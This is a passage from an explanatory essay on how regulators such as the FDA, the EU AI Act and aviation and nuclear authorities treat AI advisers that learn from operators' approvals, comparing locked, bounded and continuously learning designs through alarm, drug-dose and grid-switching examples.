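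Innolitics strongly supports this exchange, arguing that a study done months before launch measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also expects the change to save companies money, which would benefit its clients. The argument is convincing for faults that are frequent and quickly visible, but weaker for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 decisions, because patients may be harmed before monitoring detects it.

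The FDA has a mixed record on accepting data collected after release in place of evidence gathered before sale. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), earlier FDA guidance allowed such data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. In April 2026, it refused to exempt certain radiology devices from premarket review. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency rejected makers' own monitoring plans as a substitute, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring. However, MedTech Dive describes a pilot programme called TEMPO that lets companies collect real-world data on digital health products while exempt from premarket authorisation requirements.

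Lenz also points out that current quality rules require makers to verify a device again when they change its design, but a generative AI device may change continuously or get worse without any distinct design change. An adviser that learns from each click would raise the same problem. If each of 1,000 clicks moves a score slightly, no single movement clearly counts as a new design, but together they may reverse the advice. A maker could address this by limiting the total change since the last tested version.

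The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* doesn't settle these questions. It says it is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

### What companies, hospitals and doctors asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports asking for more evidence when a device acts more independently or its mistakes would do more harm, but opposes using these two factors to create new legal classes of device. The business lobby's main concern is that small differences between devices could lead to very different rules. It argues that makers would then design products to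 stay just below a boundary instead of reducing the real risk. For instance, a maker might replace "give 80 milligrams" with "many doctors would give 80 milligrams", although a busy doctor would probably treat both as advice.

Health-care providers were more concerned with who would be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for safety and performance because the companies are best able to evaluate their own products. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, also wants makers to be accountable. The group supports change control plans and "sandboxes" in which companies can test products under close supervision.

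Hospitals and device makers had already disagreed about monitoring. In December 2025, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA for risk-based standards that would require developers to measure performance after release. It also said existing rules did not fully account for models whose performance changes over time. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposed universal monitoring requirements and argued that existing quality rules provide strong protection, MedTech Dive reports.

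Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but don't always. A vendor can compare results across many hospitals, which a single hospital can't. But when software learns from approvals, hospital staff also contribute to its faults. If an overloaded ward accepts every recommendation, the vendor may not know that the ward was short-staffed. Making vendors responsible would therefore work best if hospitals had to tell them about staffing problems, and if vendors recorded which staff responses had changed each version of the software.

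### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include some software in regulated products, such as medical devices, and standalone systems for certain uses, such as safety components in electricity supply. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the act's requirements.

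A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a system keeps learning in use, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

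This resembles the FDA's change control plan, but the act's rule explicitly covers continuous learning. For example, an adviser could adjust its recommended valve setting after every shift if the provider had documented and assessed the range of possible settings. The act does not specify how precise this documentation must be. A statement that "the system will improve with use" would give an assessor nothing to check, so useful documentation needs limits and tests like those in an FDA plan.

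Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. The pump adviser created such a loop when it recommended a shortcut and then learned from the operators who followed it. The article requires appropriate countermeasures but doesn't name them, so two companies could interpret it very differently.

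Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of automation bias. A warning on the screen might help meet this requirement, but awareness alone may not make operators reject more bad advice. The article would be more effective if assessors asked for the results of planted test cases.

Under Article 25 of the act, a company or hospital that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A hospital could therefore become legally responsible for the altered system if it turns on local learning that the original provider had not planned for and this affects compliance.

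These rules do not apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Most systems that private companies put on the market before these dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore avoid the new duties by releasing a system early and not changing its design significantly, even if a change would make it safer.

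### Aviation and nuclear power

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning that assists or works with people. It covers models that engineers train and freeze before approval, and excludes learning during operation. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, makes a similar distinction in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It calls a system that has finished learning "learned AI" and one that keeps learning in operation "learning AI", and treats assuring their safety as separate problems.

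This caution fits how regulators approve aircraft. They certify a design, and every aircraft of that design is supposed to match it. If each aircraft learned from its own pilots, a fleet of 100 could soon contain 100 different systems, and a safe flight by one would be weaker evidence that the others are safe.

Aviation can still learn from its operators when the software is locked. After the Bedford crash, for example, people studied flight records and used the results to warn pilots about skipped checks.

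Nuclear regulators judge a change by its possible effects. In the United States, the rule 10 CFR 50.59 allows a nuclear plant to make some changes without prior permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The plant must first evaluate the change against a list of criteria. It needs permission if, for example, the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of a known type of accident, or make a new type possible. A British site licence similarly requires operators to control any modification that may affect safety and to classify it by its importance.

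Unlike a change control plan, which lists the changes a maker may make, the American nuclear rule lists the effects a change must not have. The rule can therefore allow changes that nobody predicted, but each change needs its own evaluation. If an adviser's recommendations affected equipment or procedures in the plant's safety analysis, updating the adviser every night could require nightly evaluations. Engineers could avoid this by evaluating the whole range of possible recommendations once and then restricting the adviser to that range.

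In 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators ask developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts, much as the FDA does for medical devices in its 2026 paper.

### Whether to lock a system or let it adapt

The main argument for locking a system is that operators use the version that someone tested. If it fails, investigators know which version was running and who approved it. Operators also have time to learn when to distrust it. A system that adapts online may change so much within days that earlier test results are a poor guide to its current advice.

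But locking the software doesn't stop the conditions around it from changing. In the earlier simulation with emergency-department records, a fixed model did slightly worse than regularly retrained ones. The FDA has asked for ways to detect and address declining performance in devices already in use, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. A locked system can also cause harm directly. If a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units and nobody updates the dose adviser, the adviser may recommend the wrong dose for every patient.

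Some invented numbers show how the best choice depends on the quality of the updates. Suppose a dose adviser makes ten harmful mistakes in its first month, and the number rises by one each month as drugs and patients change. Every update brings it back to ten a month. However, each update also has a 10 per cent chance of introducing a fault that causes 50 extra mistakes before the hospital restores the old version. Over 18 months, the expected results are:

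| Updates | Ordinary mistakes | Extra mistakes from faulty updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 0 | 333 |
| Every three months | 198 | 25 | 223 |
| Every week | 180 | 385 | 565 |

Updating every three months is better than locking the system, but weekly updating is worse than either. Occasional updates provide most of the benefit by correcting the system's slow decline, and each further update adds another chance of a fault. Weekly updates are smaller, so each may be less likely to cause a fault. Weekly updating would be the best of the three options if that chance were below about 1 per cent per update.

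How quickly faults are detected matters just as much. If each fault caused more than 270 extra mistakes before anyone noticed, even the three-monthly schedule would do worse than locking. The calculation also assumes that every sound update repairs the decline. Retraining on approvals might not, because doctors may have missed the decline or grown used to it.

A learning system can keep records too, which weakens the argument about accountability. If the company stores every version and the operator responses that produced it, investigators can reconstruct the advice an operator saw. This is easy for an adviser with a few hundred scores and harder for a large model that another company updates without notice. Even with perfect records, somebody has to take responsibility for a change that no person reviewed. Under a change control plan, the maker accepts that responsibility when it sets the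 limits.

A company can improve a locked system without waiting years. It can submit a new version whenever it has evidence that one is needed, and regulators could review urgent corrections faster. The case for continuous learning is strongest when conditions change faster than people can review updates, mistakes do little harm, and their results appear quickly, but few safety-critical decisions meet all three criteria.

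### Three changes learned from approvals

Consider an adviser that reorders alarms, one that changes a drug dose and one that proposes a new way to switch an electricity grid. Each has learned the change from its operators' responses. The three approaches would handle them as follows:

| Learned change | Locked until reapproved | Changeable within agreed limits | Continuously learning |
|---|---|---|---|
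| Reorder alarms | Safe but slow to remove a nuisance | Allowed if serious alarms stay visible | Acceptable for minor alarms |
| Alter a drug dose | Suitable for most changes | Allowed within a narrow range after tests on patient outcomes | Too dangerous |
| Propose a new grid-switching action | Suitable until engineers have studied the action | Allowed only if the original review covered the action | Too dangerous |

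**Reordering alarms.** Suppose operators at the chemical plant usually deal with pressure alarms before level alarms, so the adviser moves pressure alarms up the list. This doesn't remove any alarms, but on a screen with room for ten, an alarm that falls from third to twelfth place disappears from view. During a flood of alarms like the one at Milford Haven, an operator might never scroll down to it.

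A sensible rule would keep every safety alarm at the top in a fixed order and let the adviser rearrange only the others. Engineers could test this rule once by replaying past emergencies with the worst order it allows. The adviser could then keep learning within the rule without each new order being reviewed.

In the United States, workplace safety rules require plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to review changes to their technology, equipment and procedures in writing. Reviewing the rule the adviser uses to reorder its list would be more practical than reviewing each new list. The EU's AI Act might not apply, because its infrastructure category covers electricity, gas, heating and water supply but not chemical production in general. It could still apply if the adviser were a safety component of a regulated product.

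Suppose a system recommends 100 milligrams of a drug, and doctors repeatedly reduce this to 80 for elderly patients. After several hundred corrections, the system starts to recommend 80. The doctors may have reduced the dose because they noticed that elderly patients clear the drug more slowly, or because the hospital ran short of 100-milligram tablets for a month and they kept the habit afterwards.

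The corrections are a good reason to investigate the dose, but not to change it automatically. A lower dose may cause fewer side effects, which doctors notice quickly, but leave more infections untreated, which they may discover later or never connect with the dose. Doctors' responses can also be unreliable, as with the kidney alerts, where most overrides were inappropriate.

A change control plan could allow dose reductions of up to 20 per cent for a named group of patients, once tests show that treatment still works. A change for one hospital would need evidence that its patients differ from those elsewhere, since its doctors may only have different habits. The plan should exclude any dose outside the drug's approved range, even if many doctors prefer it.

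Innolitics notes that the FDA's 2026 paper treats advice on adjusting long-acting insulin as high-risk, even when the software only provides information. But some dose software may not count as a medical device. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment and whether the professional can independently review the reasons for its advice. If a product falls outside the FDA's rules, no change control plan applies, and the hospital must set its own limits.

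Grid operators open and close switches to route power around faults. Suppose an adviser offers a list of 50 switching actions. During summer peaks, experienced operators often reject them and connect two substations by a route that isn't on the list. The adviser stores these corrections and starts to recommend the new route.

This is a larger change than adjusting a score, because the original tests never included the action. The operators may have used it only when they knew that a particular line was cool or a repair crew was standing by. If the adviser recommends the route without that information, the route could overload another line and spread the blackout it was meant to prevent.

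Under the AI Act, an AI adviser that is a safety component in electricity supply is high-risk. Adding an unplanned action that affects compliance would be a substantial modification and require a new assessment. For this category, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. Good internal engineers could complete it quickly, but the provider would gain from approving its own change.

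The American grid standard CIP-010 requires utilities to authorise and document certain changes to the software and settings of important control systems. If the adviser learns a new action without a software update, the change might not appear in those records. A utility should therefore record changes to the adviser's list of actions as carefully as new software.

Engineers can test a switching action more thoroughly than a new drug dose, because they understand how electricity flows through a network. They can simulate the new route under 500 patterns of demand, removing each of 3,000 lines in turn to see whether the grid survives. At a hundredth of a second per calculation, these 1.5 million cases would take about four hours. The adviser could propose the operators' route for this study, and engineers could add it to the list with a rule stating when operators may use it.
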